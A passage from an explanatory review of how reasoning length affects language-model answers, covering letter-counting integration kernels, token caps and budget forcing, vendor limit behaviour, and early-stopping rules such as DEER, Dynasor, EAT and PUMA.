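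Monkeys show a similar pattern. In *Ongoing, rational calibration of reward-driven perceptual biases*, three monkeys judged the direction of moving dots when one direction earned a larger reward. All three chose that direction too often, particularly when the motion was weak. They rarely misjudged strong motion, so they had evidently learned the task and were not just choosing the direction with the larger reward.

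A reward can also bias a single decision in two opposing directions. *Multiphasic value biases in fast-paced decisions* used electrical recordings from people's brains to follow how they prepared each response. Preparation for the more valuable response began earlier and was ahead when the stimulus appeared, but preparation for the less valuable response rose more steeply. In the theory's terms, the starting point favoured the more valuable answer, while the rate of build-up favoured the less valuable one. These biases partly cancel, so the final choices alone would show only their net effect.

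Shinn and colleagues (2020) tried to separate several such influences in monkeys. The monkeys did a colour-matching task in which one answer earned a larger reward, and in some trials the useful evidence began only after a delay. PyDDM's *Shinn et al. (2020)*, a page of code for fitting decision models, describes their model. The model represents urgency either by amplifying the evidence more as time passes or by lowering the decision threshold. Accumulated evidence also leaks, so older evidence fades. Reward can bias the decision at the beginning, by shifting the starting point towards the answer with the larger reward, or at the end, through what the code calls a mapping error, in which the monkey reaches the threshold for the less rewarded answer but gives the other one.

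The effect of a starting-point bias depends heavily on where the total leaks to. In most leaky models the total decays towards zero, so an initial leaning fades along with everything else, but in this one it decays towards the biased starting point. Take a drift of 0.1, a leak that removes a tenth of the total per unit of time, and a decision-maker who starts at −1, leaning the wrong way. If the total leaks towards zero, accuracy at a very late deadline is 67%, the same as without the leaning. If it leaks towards −1, accuracy is 50%, and waiting longer will not improve it. The code can also move this resting point further towards the better-paid answer over time, which makes the bias grow.

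Mapping errors don't depend on time. If a monkey makes a mapping error in 10% of its decisions for the less rewarded answer, it can never get more than 90% of those questions right, however long it looks. A reasoning model that reached one conclusion but gave its default answer instead would be making the same kind of error. Giving it more tokens would not help, because its reasoning was already correct.

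### How researchers measure which evidence counted

Kiani and colleagues compared early and late motion to find out which parts of the display had influenced the choice. An integration kernel measures this influence at every position in a sequence, with one weight per position. The larger the weight, the more strongly evidence at that position affects the decision.

*Counting on Thinking* estimated such kernels for language models with the letter game, where the question is which of two letters is more common. In the main version, the researchers filled in "WAIT" as the model's reply to every letter but the last, so it always received the full sequence. A sequence typically had 40 letters, 22 of one and 18 of the other. The researchers then had the model answer from the same conversation both directly and after reasoning.

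For every trial they recorded y, the difference between the model's final scores for the two letters. A positive y means that the model preferred the first letter, and a larger y means that it preferred it more strongly. They coded each position i as x(i) = +1 if it held the first letter, −1 if it held the second, and 0 if it held some other letter meant as a distraction. The regression is

y = b + w(1)x(1) + w(2)x(2) + … + w(40)x(40) + error

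The weight w(i) is the influence of position i, and the constant b captures any preference for one letter that doesn't depend on the sequence. Because the letters at each position vary from trial to trial, the regression can separate the effect of the seventh letter, for example, from that of the other 39. With this many weights to estimate, chance patterns in the data can make some look large. To limit this, the researchers used ridge regression. It minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on the squared weights, so a weight becomes large only if the data clearly support it.

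The sequence K, K, M shows why the shape of the kernel matters. With equal weights of 0.4, the total is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the model correctly chooses K. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the total is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the model chooses M because the last letter has the most weight. Counting gives every letter the same weight, so a kernel of any other shape departs from counting.

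A simpler method is to assume the kernel's shape and estimate a single number. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, weight each piece of evidence by its age, using a parameter β. All evidence counts equally when β is zero. When β is positive, the weight of old evidence is exp(−β × age), so with β = 0.1 an observation from ten rounds ago counts 37% as much as the latest one. A negative β favours the earliest evidence. Estimating β takes far less data than estimating 40 separate weights, but this method would miss a kernel that is high at both ends and low in the middle.

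### Seven language models count letters

In *Counting on Thinking*, when models answered directly, the last letters in the sequence influenced their answers by far the most, averaged over seven models. The first letters had a little influence and the middle ones very little. Relying on recent letters is a poor strategy. Counting all 40 letters always gives the right answer, but in a sequence with 22 of one letter and 18 of the other, naming the last letter is right 55% of the time, and going by the majority of the last five is right 60% of the time.

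The models did about as badly as this suggests. The study scored them by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct letter. Lower scores are better, and a model that considers both letters equally likely scores 0.69. The average score for direct answers was close to 0.69, and it was higher than that in all but the two easiest conditions. Longer sequences made the scores worse, even though the more common letter led by more in them.

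After reasoning, the kernel was nearly flat, and scores improved at every sequence length and difficulty level. The weights were also larger overall, but partly because models give more extreme scores after reasoning, so the evidence for better counting is the kernel's flat shape rather than the size of the weights.

The researchers then examined how reasoning had this effect. Reasoning changed the text between the letters and the answer. In sample traces, the models went through the letters in order and wrote down counts, then used those counts to answer. A small Gemma model from Google went through the whole sequence a second time to check. The researchers also recorded attention, which measures how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one, in four models. Even after reasoning, these models' attention still fell mainly on the first and last letters when they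 answered.

The researchers conclude that reasoning probably constructs a count that the model did not have before. They don't rule out that the model already had a running count and reasoning only made it easier to use. Attention alone cannot settle this, because a model can attend to a token without being influenced by it and because the researchers chose the traces as illustrations. They propose changing the written counts to see whether the answer changes too.

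Practice did not improve direct answers. When the models played ten games in a row and learned after each one whether they had been right, they assigned less and less probability to the correct letter. Their choices also became less random, and the final letter influenced them more. The feedback never told them how to count, and the growing conversation may have distracted them. The result is still a reason to be wary of using a model's confidence to decide when to stop, because confidence rose here as performance fell.

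The models in this study were fairly small, with at most 12 billion parameters active for each token. The letters came in separate turns, and Qwen's models used different sampling settings with and without reasoning. Guiomar and colleagues tested a wider range of models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, on a different task. In each round, the player presses one of four buttons and sees red or green. Three buttons show red half the time, and one shows it 90% of the time. After 2 to 15 rounds, the player has to identify that button. The 46 people who completed the experiment succeeded in about 61% of games, compared with 67.8% for a perfect player and 25% for guessing.

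This task separates two kinds of mistake, pressing uninformative buttons and drawing the wrong conclusion from what the buttons showed. In eight models tested at low and high effort, high effort reduced the losses from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and the losses from poor button presses by only 3.0. It also helped models benefit from more evidence. Success rose by about 40 points between the shortest and longest games at high effort, but by only about 3 for models that had to reply with a single token. Without reasoning, these models hardly used the additional evidence, which fits the low weights that direct answers gave to most of the letters. Since the comparison is between effort settings, it doesn't show what would happen if a cap cut a high-effort trace short.

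### Where reasoning differs from gathering evidence

When the dots disappear after 200 milliseconds, a monkey loses evidence it would otherwise have seen. A model that counts letters has all 40 before it starts reasoning, so ending its trace early only limits how much it can process them. There is therefore no reason to expect its accuracy to grow with the square root of the trace's length, as accuracy does when independent pieces of evidence arrive at a steady rate. It could stay near chance for a while and jump when the model finishes counting.

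An unfinished count could also create a new bias. Suppose a cap ends the trace after the model has counted the first 20 of the 40 letters, and the model answers from this partial count, guessing if there is a tie. It will be right 73% of the time, much more often than with a direct answer. But its kernel will favour the early letters, while the kernel for direct answers favours the late ones. *Counting on Thinking* compared only direct answers and finished traces, so it could not have detected this effect. If it happens, cutting reasoning short would give the model a bias that depends on the order in which it works, rather than restoring the bias of its direct answers.

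The length of the traces also fits a counting procedure better than a threshold on evidence. In the drift diffusion model, decisions take longer when the evidence is weaker. The reasoning traces grew markedly as the number of letters increased, but much less as the two counts got closer. A model that stopped at a threshold could have stopped early, once one letter had an unbeatable lead.

Finally, much of what a model reads late in its trace is text it wrote itself. If it miscounts at the twelfth letter, every later total contains the error, so later steps do not provide independent evidence the way new dots do. The model can correct the mistake by going through the original letters again, but not by rereading the total. Two traces of the same length may therefore differ greatly in how much they help a model correct an early error.

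## What models answer when a token cap cuts them off

The answer a model gives at a token cap depends on the unfinished reasoning trace and on how the software closes it. Some limits stop generation without closing the trace, so the model gives no answer.

### How software enforces a cap

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, spell out a procedure that follows Qwen's documentation.

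1. The software starts the model on the question with a maximum of B tokens and counts them as the model writes.
2. If the model writes its closing tag before the count reaches B, the trace stands as it is.
3. If the count reaches B first, the software stops generation and appends a sentence about limited time and the closing tag.
4. In a second call, the model continues from that text for up to 16 tokens, and the scoring code looks there for an answer letter. If it finds none, the answer counts as wrong.

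A cap of B = 512 tokens cuts the last 388 tokens from a trace that would have run to 900 and leaves a 300-token trace intact.

This is one half of budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in January 2025. The other half, adding "Wait" as in the raspberry example, sets a minimum length. They made s1-32B by fine-tuning an older Qwen model on only 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. When it stopped by itself, it solved 15 of the 30 problems (50%) from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Adding "Wait" raised this to 17 (57%). The gain levelled off at six additions, and adding the word too often could send the model into a loop.

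Muennighoff and colleagues also scored methods on control, the share of runs whose length stays within set limits. A forced marker scores 100%, which a request in the prompt cannot guarantee. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) combines the two halves to fix the length exactly. The software keeps adding "Wait" until the count reaches the target, then allows the closing marker. All traces have the same length, but some contain reasoning the model would not have written by itself.

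### What callers can set in 2026

Commercial output limits cut the model off, so a run that reaches the limit while still reasoning gives no answer. OpenAI's sample code prints "Ran out of tokens during reasoning" when this happens. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes its output limit as a hard cutoff and says the model doesn't adjust its reasoning to fit. A request that hits the limit during reasoning comes back as "incomplete", with truncated or empty text. Google recommends lowering the thinking level rather than the output limit.

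Token budgets for reasoning alone are disappearing. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude models numbered 4.7 or higher reject any request that includes one. Some older models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, still accept a budget of at least 1,024 tokens, but Anthropic's *Extended thinking* calls it "a target rather than a strict cap". Google warns that its Gemini 2.5 models may also overshoot or undershoot a numeric budget. Prompting a model to reason less isn't a reliable substitute. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.2 still thought at medium effort and above when told to "Answer directly without deliberating".

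Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, documents no way to close the reasoning trace at a chosen token and ask for an answer. Researchers who cap these models' reasoning with the output limit will therefore get missing answers as well as changed ones, and will have to distinguish between them.

### When a cut trace seemed worse than none

Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, set token limits on four leading models of late 2025: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. They measured how many tokens each model used without a limit, then allowed it 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number on AIME problems. They also told the models to answer without any reasoning.

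When limited to half its usual length, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 53% of the problems without reasoning but only 17% with it. At 30% of its usual length, it solved 47% without reasoning and 7% with it. Gemini solved 67% without reasoning and 17% with a tenth of its usual tokens. Grok, by contrast, solved 83% with a tenth of its usual tokens and 97% with seven-tenths. These percentages are all consistent with a test of 30 problems. If there were 30, DeepSeek's drop from 53% to 17% was a drop from 16 right answers to 5, which is unlikely to be chance.

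Su and colleagues suggest that the cut leaves a model in an inconsistent state, with quantities defined but not calculated, and that the model then makes up an ending. Models that training has made dependent on finishing their traces would be affected most. The cut did less harm when the reasoning was written as program code than as prose. With 30% of its usual tokens, Gemini solved 43% of the problems when it reasoned in code and none when it reasoned in written comments. The researchers suggest that the purpose of a program is still clear from an unfinished loop, but there is no way to tell what would have followed when a sentence breaks off at "therefore".

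It is also possible that many of the cut runs contained no answer. The paper describes token limits but doesn't mention a closing marker or a request for an answer, and it counts a problem as solved only if the final answer matches. A run cut off mid-trace would then count as wrong even if the model could have answered. DeepSeek's score at the tightest limit supports this explanation. The model solved nothing with a tenth of its usual tokens, and it would be strange if a little reasoning stopped it from solving the half of the problems it can solve directly.

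Grok's robustness might come from the token limits too. If the limits were set as a share of its average trace length, and a few very long traces raised that average, Grok could have finished most problems within a fraction of it. Grok's service may also not have counted hidden reasoning towards the limit. In either case, Grok would look robust without having answered from an unfinished trace. The number of runs that ended without an answer would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report it.

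### Answers forced after a short trace

Carlon and colleagues obtained an answer from every unfinished trace and found that even a short trace helped. Their main method was to close the trace and take the answer letter with the highest probability of being the next token. On finished traces, this method matched the model's own answer at least 98.3% of the time.

On 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, Qwen3-14B got 50.4% right without reasoning. It got 60.0% with a cap of 512 tokens, 70.8% with 2,048, and 76.6% with 8,192, which was almost the same as with no cap. So cutting a trace short needn't leave a model worse off than not reasoning. This doesn't refute *Broken Chains*, which used other models and harder problems. Half-finished reasoning may be enough to choose among ten options but not to produce an AIME answer, which can be any whole number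 from 0 to 999.

To check that the content of the trace was responsible, and not just the extra text, the researchers replaced each unfinished trace with one of three texts of the same length: reasoning about a different question, the original tokens in shuffled order, or random tokens. Reasoning about a different question lowered accuracy by 17.8 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 18.1 for gpt-oss-20b. Shuffled and random tokens lowered it by less, perhaps because coherent reasoning about another question led the model towards that question's answer letter.

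Higher average accuracy doesn't show how many capped answers just repeat the direct answer. Carlon and colleagues examined what would have happened to wrong answers without the cut. When Qwen's answer at a cut was wrong, a long continuation corrected it in 26.5% to 38.2% of cases, depending on the test and the cap, so more reasoning would not have fixed most of these errors. Asking for an answer immediately gave the right one in 20.0% to 30.1% of cases. Between 35.8% and 55.8% of the continuations ended with the original wrong answer.

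### Two runs stopped at the same token

Carlon and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether methods that shorten reasoning improve the early answer or only make the model finish sooner. Comparing accuracy with the length of finished traces cannot separate these effects, so they ran each question under two conditions and compared the answers at the same token count. They call this design matched-horizon.

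For Qwen3-14B, one run had an ordinary prompt. The other had a prompt that announced a token limit and asked for concise reasoning. The software cut both at B tokens. If a run had already finished, its own answer counted; otherwise, its forced answer did. Let Y(B) be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The effect of the prompt at B is then

τ(B) = average of [Y(B) with the prompt − Y(B) without it]

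over all questions and three repeats of each.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models have an effort setting, so the researchers let the model choose the stopping point. They ran a question at low or medium effort until the model finished, then cut the high-effort trace for the same question to the same number of tokens. They gave both traces back to the model with the same medium-effort prompt and recorded its answers. Any difference between the answers therefore had to come from the traces, not the effort setting used for answering.

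At a fixed cap, each pair of runs falls into one of four groups: both have finished, neither has, only the first has, or only the second has. The overall accuracy difference is the sum of p × d over the four groups, where p is a group's share of all pairs and d is the accuracy difference within it. For example, if only the low-effort run has finished in 40% of pairs, and it is 30 points more accurate in those pairs, that group contributes 12 points to the overall difference. If neither run has finished in another 50%, and low effort is 2 points ahead there, that group contributes 1 point.

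The results for gpt-oss were similar. On MMLU-Pro and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, finished low- and medium-effort traces were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than high-effort traces cut at the same length. When both runs were capped at 512 tokens, lower effort was 2.8 to 19.0 points more accurate. Pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points to this lead, while pairs in which neither had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2. So lower effort did better under the tight cap mainly because it had finished and high effort had not. High effort was sometimes more accurate when it could run to the end.

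Stating a token limit in the prompt shortened Qwen's traces by 12% to 17%, almost regardless of its size. Accuracy at the same token count hardly changed, with differences between −0.9 and +2.0 points. An instruction to reason concisely and prioritise an early usable answer worked better, raising accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5% in a separate run with eight repeats per question. Some of this gain came from finishing earlier, but roughly half came from the 62% of pairs in which neither run had finished, where accuracy was 2.7 points higher with the instruction. By 2,048 tokens the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

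### Confident errors after an early finish

Accuracy depends only on which option the model rates most likely. Carlon and colleagues also scored the probabilities with two measures, both better when lower. Log loss, the same negative logarithm used in *Counting on Thinking*, grows without limit as the probability of the correct option approaches zero. The Brier score sums the squared errors over all the options and cannot exceed 2.

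In all eight comparisons, lower-effort traces that finished were more accurate than high-effort traces that were cut off. The finished traces also had better Brier scores in seven comparisons, but the cut-off traces had better log loss in all eight.

An example with four options shows how this can happen. Suppose model A has finished reasoning and is right 70% of the time. It always puts nearly all the probability on its choice, and when it is wrong, it gives the correct option a probability of 1 in 10,000. Model B is still reasoning and is right 50% of the time. It always gives its choice a probability of 50% and splits the rest evenly among the other three.

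| | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, finished and certain | 70% | 0.60 | 2.76 |
| B, unfinished and unsure | 50% | 0.67 | 1.24 |

A's few errors dominate its log loss because each has a loss of 9.2. In the real data, between 20.9% and 36.0% of the answers from finished lower-effort traces gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000. For cut high-effort traces, the range was 0.2% to 11.7%. When a lower-effort run was wrong, it often gave a wrong option a probability close to 1. An operator who stops a model as soon as one option becomes very probable would accept many such errors.

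### When the closing marker does not end the reasoning

Carlon and colleagues took the answer from the next token or the next 16 tokens, which left the model almost no room to keep reasoning. A model given more room may keep reasoning, as Nguyen and colleagues found with Qwen3.5-4B. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, call this spurious termination. They tested four open-weight models on five sets of mathematics and science questions. Two readiness rules decided where to insert the closing marker, and a cap closed any trace that ran too long. They then counted how often the model wrote a second closing marker during its answer.

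Qwen3-14B wrote a second closing marker in 1% to 3% of runs, depending on the rule. The rate was 16% to 28% for R1-Distill-14B, a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and 23% to 34% for QwQ-32B, an older Qwen reasoning model. On one of the mathematics sets, R1-Distill-14B never wrote a second marker after closing the trace itself. Second markers were rare when one of the rules removed less than a fifth of the trace, but appeared in about 40% of runs when it removed more than nine-tenths.

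The text before the second marker read like the missing part of the trace. It tended to be longer when the rule had removed more reasoning (correlation 0.67). In one set of runs on AIME problems, it contained a median of 22 uses of "Wait", compared with a median of zero in the text after the second marker.

Koh and colleagues suspected that models give the inserted marker too little attention. Before writing a token, a language model scores each earlier token and weights it in proportion to the exponential of its score. The researchers added a constant to the marker's score. A constant of 4 multiplies the marker's weight relative to every other token by e⁴, or about 55. With this change, R1-Distill-14B wrote second markers in 3.8% of runs instead of 16.3%, and its answers shrank from 1,252 tokens to 667. The same boost to the token just before the marker made the problem worse, so the effect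 depends on the marker itself. The change had much less effect on QwQ-32B. That model also wrote a second marker in 60% of runs that began with an empty trace, so the cause may be a pattern learned in training.

Simpler remedies worked about as well on R1-Distill-14B. Inserting the marker twice reduced the rate to 4.4%, and adding a phrase introducing the answer just before the marker reduced it to 0.1% without lowering accuracy. Closing words can therefore help to end the reasoning, even though Kou and colleagues found that they made little difference to which answer Qwen3-8B gave. Forbidding the model to write a second marker lengthened the answers to 2,189 tokens and lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 69.4%. An answer without a second marker may therefore still contain resumed reasoning.

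Resumed reasoning makes a stopping rule look better than it is. R1-Distill-14B resumed reasoning on 99 problems from the MATH test and got 91.9% of them right. When the researchers boosted attention to the marker, most of the resumed reasoning disappeared and accuracy on the same problems fell to 79.8%, so the model had been making up for some of the reasoning that the rule removed. Direct answers can also contain reasoning. With an empty trace, Qwen3-14B's answers averaged 2,903 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for working, so a score for "no reasoning" can include a lot of it. The same might be true of DeepSeek's 53% in *Broken Chains*, although the instructions there asked for the answer alone.

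### A limit that made reasoning look helpful

If missing answers count as wrong, a token cap makes reasoning look harmful. When a researcher counts mistakes instead, the cap can make reasoning look helpful, as Jo found in *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026). Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. They have to drive, because the car must be there, but the model nearly always recommends walking.

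Jo ran the question with and without thinking under five system prompts, at first limiting each run's output, including any thinking, to 1,024 tokens. With thinking on, between 45% and 95% of runs recommended walking, depending on the prompt. Thinking seemed to prevent many of the errors, but 35 of the thinking runs contained no recommendation, and in 31 of these the model was still thinking when its output stopped.

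Suppose 9 of 20 runs recommend walking and the other 11 never reach an answer. The error rate is 45% if all runs are counted, but 100% if only runs with an answer are counted. Jo repeated the thinking runs with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which cut none of them short. The share that recommended walking rose to between 85% and 100%, the same range as without thinking. Thinking still helped slightly, since 9 of the 105 runs with thinking recommended driving, compared with 1 of the 105 without it.

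Forcing an answer at 1,024 tokens would have filled in the missing recommendations, but with the model's leading answer at that point rather than its conclusion. Jo discovered the mistake only by reading the runs that had no recommendation, because the error rates alone looked like evidence that thinking worked.

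## Rules that stop when the model appears ready

Unlike a token cap, a readiness rule depends on the content of the trace. It can't check the answer against a known solution, so it relies on signals that usually accompany finished reasoning. Any of these signals can appear too early, in which case the model's final answer is whichever one it favoured at that point.

### Agreement between forced answers

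Liu and Wang's rule, which other researchers call Answer Convergence, stops after k identical forced answers in a row. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, built a looser version into a system called Dynasor. Every 64 tokens, Dynasor inserts "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and records the answer that follows. It then deletes both and lets the model carry on. If y(k) is the latest answer, the rule computes

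C(k) = (how many of the last w answers equal y(k)) / w

and stops when C(k) reaches a threshold τ. With τ = 1, all w answers must agree, as in Liu and Wang's rule. Dynasor ignores any answer that contains a word such as "wait" or "hmm". Fu and colleagues argue that a model that keeps giving the same answer is unlikely to change it, though they acknowledge that answers settle whether or not they are correct.

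In an invented trace, a model must count the whole numbers from 1 to 50 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The software forces an answer at six checkpoints, and the model finishes just after the last one.

| Checkpoint | What the model has just done | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Added 16 multiples of 3 and 10 multiples of 5 | 26 |
| 2 | Recounted the multiples of 3 | 26 |
| 3 | Recounted the multiples of 5 | 26 |
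| 4 | Noticed that it had counted 15, 30 and 45 twice | 23 |
| 5 | Repeated the subtraction | 23 |
| 6 | Listed all the numbers and counted them | 23 |

With k = 1, 2 or 3, the rule stops on 26, which is wrong. With k = 4 or more, it never stops the trace, because neither answer appears four times in a row, and the model finishes on 23. Every value of k that saves tokens here therefore gives the wrong answer. Dynasor's rule with w = 4 and τ = 0.75 stops on 23, but only at checkpoint 6, when there are almost no tokens left to save.

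A longer window resembles a higher threshold on evidence. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and each forced answer is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Each agreeing answer then adds log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to the log odds. After three in a row, the answer is 93% likely to be right, and after four, 97%. But the forced answers in the example are not independent. Recounting the multiples cannot reveal a double count, so checkpoints 2 and 3 provide no evidence about the mistake, and 26 is no more likely to be right after three appearances than after one. The rule also restarts its count whenever the answer changes, while Wald's test keeps a running total. Under Wald's test, the three 26s would still count after the answer changed to 23, and the two answers would be tied at checkpoint 6.

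*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) measured the effect of longer windows on 3,420 traces of two small models solving maths problems.

| Answers that must agree | Stops on an answer the model later abandons | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 92% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 13% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8% |

Lengthening the window helps at first, but some wrong answers last longer than any window that still saves a useful number of tokens. On one problem, a model gave 37 at ten checks in a row before it reached the correct answer, 46. The errors also lean one way. With a window of 12, the rule stopped 216 times on an answer that the model would have abandoned. In 155 of these cases the model would have corrected a mistake, and in only 16 would it have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. (In the other 45, both answers were wrong.)

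Some early answers may not reflect a settled conclusion. When Mo and colleagues used two different wordings to request an answer from the same unfinished trace, the answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 16% in the last third. A model that has to answer before it has worked anything out will still give an answer, and it may give the same one at the next check.

In Liu and Wang's own tests, stopping on agreement worked for simple factual questions but not for competition math. R1-Qwen-32B used 37% fewer tokens on the factual questions, and its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 38.4%. But its accuracy fell from 91% to 55% on MATH-500 and from 73.3% to 13.3% on AIME problems.

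### Confidence in a single answer

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, proposed a rule called DEER that needs only one forced answer. Whenever the model writes "Wait", the software replaces the word with a request for a final answer. At each of the n tokens of this trial answer, it notes the probability of the likeliest token, and then takes the average:

C = (p(1) + p(2) + … + p(n)) / n

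If C is above 0.95, the software ends the reasoning trace. Otherwise it discards the trial answer and the model continues from where it was. On four sets of maths and science questions, this rule shortened R1-Distill-14B's output by 43%, and accuracy rose from 67.6% to 69.3%. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 saved few additional tokens on a smaller model but made it much less accurate. In the 2026 conference version, Yang and colleagues report average accuracy gains of 0.3% to 5.0% across 11 models.

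A rule that stops when the model is confident tends to stop early if the model is sure of its first guess. Qwen3-8B recommended walking to the car wash in nearly all of its direct answers, so a confidence rule would probably have stopped it at the first check.

Averaging token probabilities can also hide uncertainty about the answer itself. Suppose a trial answer has 20 tokens, of which 19 are formatting that the model predicts with certainty and one is a choice between two numbers with a probability of 0.5 each. The average is 0.975, so the rule stops even though the model is evenly split between the two numbers. A later version of DEER uses the geometric mean, which is lower when one token is uncertain, but here it is 0.966 and the rule still stops. The problem is worst for computer programs because so much of their text is predictable. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the first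 20 tokens are only imports and a function declaration, so a short trial answer contains none of the solution.

Qwen3 models were too confident for DEER's original rule, so DEER added a requirement that the model write its own closing marker after the trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tested the two conditions separately on MATH-500, and the marker alone gave higher accuracy than confidence alone. Part of DEER's success on these models therefore comes from a stopping habit they learned in training.

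A threshold that suits one model or task can be useless on another. *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) tested adapted versions of both kinds of rule on 768 questions. DEER's confidence never rose above 0.86, so it never stopped a trace at a threshold of 0.95. Answer Convergence, with a window of ten, stopped 765 traces early and got 522 questions right. On ProofWriter, a test of logical deduction, it got only 105 of 256 right.

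Where DEER's threshold suits the model, confidence seems to be a better signal than agreement. Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 variants of the agreement rule, and when saving 28% of tokens, the best lost 6.0 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 0.5 for DEER. Other researchers combine the signals. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) found that rules based on a single confidence reading often stop while recent answers are still changing, and that requiring several steps to agree makes this much rarer. CoDE-Stop, the rule in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026), tracks how confidence changes over the trace, because wrong traces tend to be long and to have less reliable confidence.

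### Entropy after the closing marker

Trial answers take tokens to write. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, avoid this by looking at a single token. After each paragraph of the trace, the software temporarily appends the closing marker and reads off the model's probabilities for the next token. Their entropy is

H = −Σ p log p

summed over all possible tokens. It is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. The software keeps a running mean M and a running variance V of this entropy, and updates them after each paragraph:

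M ← 0.8M + 0.2H

V ← 0.8V + 0.2(H − M)²

The rule stops reasoning when V, after a correction for the first few paragraphs, falls below a chosen threshold. On MATH-500 and AIME problems, this saved 12% to 22% of tokens without reducing accuracy. A smaller model can compute the entropy from the visible text. Wang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide when to stop a 70-billion-parameter model.

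The rule requires the entropy to be steady, but it doesn't have to be low. If a model stays evenly split between two answers, H remains at 0.69 and V shrinks towards zero, so the rule stops the trace just as it would if the model were certain. Stopping may be sensible, since the last few paragraphs have made no difference. But the forced answer is close to a coin flip, and even a slight preference for the first-listed option would decide it.

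### Text that repeats itself

In the invented trace, the model recounted the multiples at checkpoints 2 and 3, which added nothing new. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) describes PUMA, a system that treats such repetition as a sign that the model may be ready to stop. PUMA converts each reasoning step into a vector, using a small language model trained to distinguish steps that make progress from steps that restate earlier ones. It flags a step if its cosine similarity to the previous step exceeds 0.35.

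A flag only triggers further checks. PUMA forces an answer at that step and another at the next flagged step, and stops if three conditions hold:

- the first answer has a confidence above 0.98;
- the two answers are the same;
- confidence has not fallen by more than 0.03 between them.

Across five models and five sets of maths and science questions, PUMA used 26.2% fewer tokens with about the same accuracy. All its parts seem to matter. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, removing the repetition check lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 56.1%, and removing the confidence requirement lowered it to 53.7%.

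Repetition is the signal most likely to stop a model that is stuck rather than finished. PUMA would probably flag checkpoints 2 and 3 of the invented trace, and would stop there if the model was confident in its answer of 26. PUMA also has a fallback for long, repetitive traces that accepts a confidence of only 0.8. On three of the models, most of the answers from this fallback (53% to 68%) were wrong but would also have been wrong after full reasoning.

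Min and colleagues reran the other rules on the same questions. Answer Convergence lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 81.7% to 23.2%, while Dynasor and DEER came within about two points of full reasoning. But checking whether the model is ready can use more tokens than stopping early saves. On graduate-level science questions, DEER made Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B generate more than four times as many tokens as it would have without a stopping rule, because DEER prompted it for so many trial answers.

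### Classifiers on the model's internal activations

A classifier can use the model's internal activations to judge whether it is ready, without requesting an answer. Its performance depends heavily on how its training labels define readiness. Liu and Wang's classifier learned to recognise settled answers, whether or not they were correct. R1-Qwen-32B scored 90% on MATH-500 with this classifier, compared with 91% without it and 55% with their agreement rule, but the classifier reduced token use by only 17%.

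*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) instead trained a classifier to predict whether each intermediate answer is correct, and stopped at the first one to score above a threshold. *LYNX* (2025) trained its classifier on answers forced at words such as "hmm" and "wait", and set the threshold to limit how often the model stops too soon. *Terminator* learns to predict the best place to end the trace.

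These classifiers may be responding to the question more than to the reasoning. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) used a model's activations before it had written anything to predict whether it would solve a maths problem. Half the problems were ones the model solved, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their classifier was right 60% to 76.4% of the time. For one of the two models, a classifier given only the problem's text was right 53.5% to 69.1% of the time. Neither model was trained to reason at length as current ones are, so the figures may differ today. But if a readiness score depends mainly on how easy a question looks, the rule will stop soonest on easy-looking questions, including those that are harder than they look.

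### Ten rules on the same traces

These papers use different models, questions and ways of counting tokens, so their results are hard to compare. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested ten rules on the same five open-weight models: Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, R1-Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b at high effort. They used eight sets of questions. Five cover maths and science, one covers programming, and two, TruthfulQA and HaluEval, test factuality.

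Each model first answered a question in full, and the software stored the trace. The software then replayed the trace from the beginning, applying every rule to only the text up to the current position. When a rule called for a stop, the software closed the trace there and had the model answer. Because all ten rules use the same trace, no rule can do better just because the model happened to reason well on its run.

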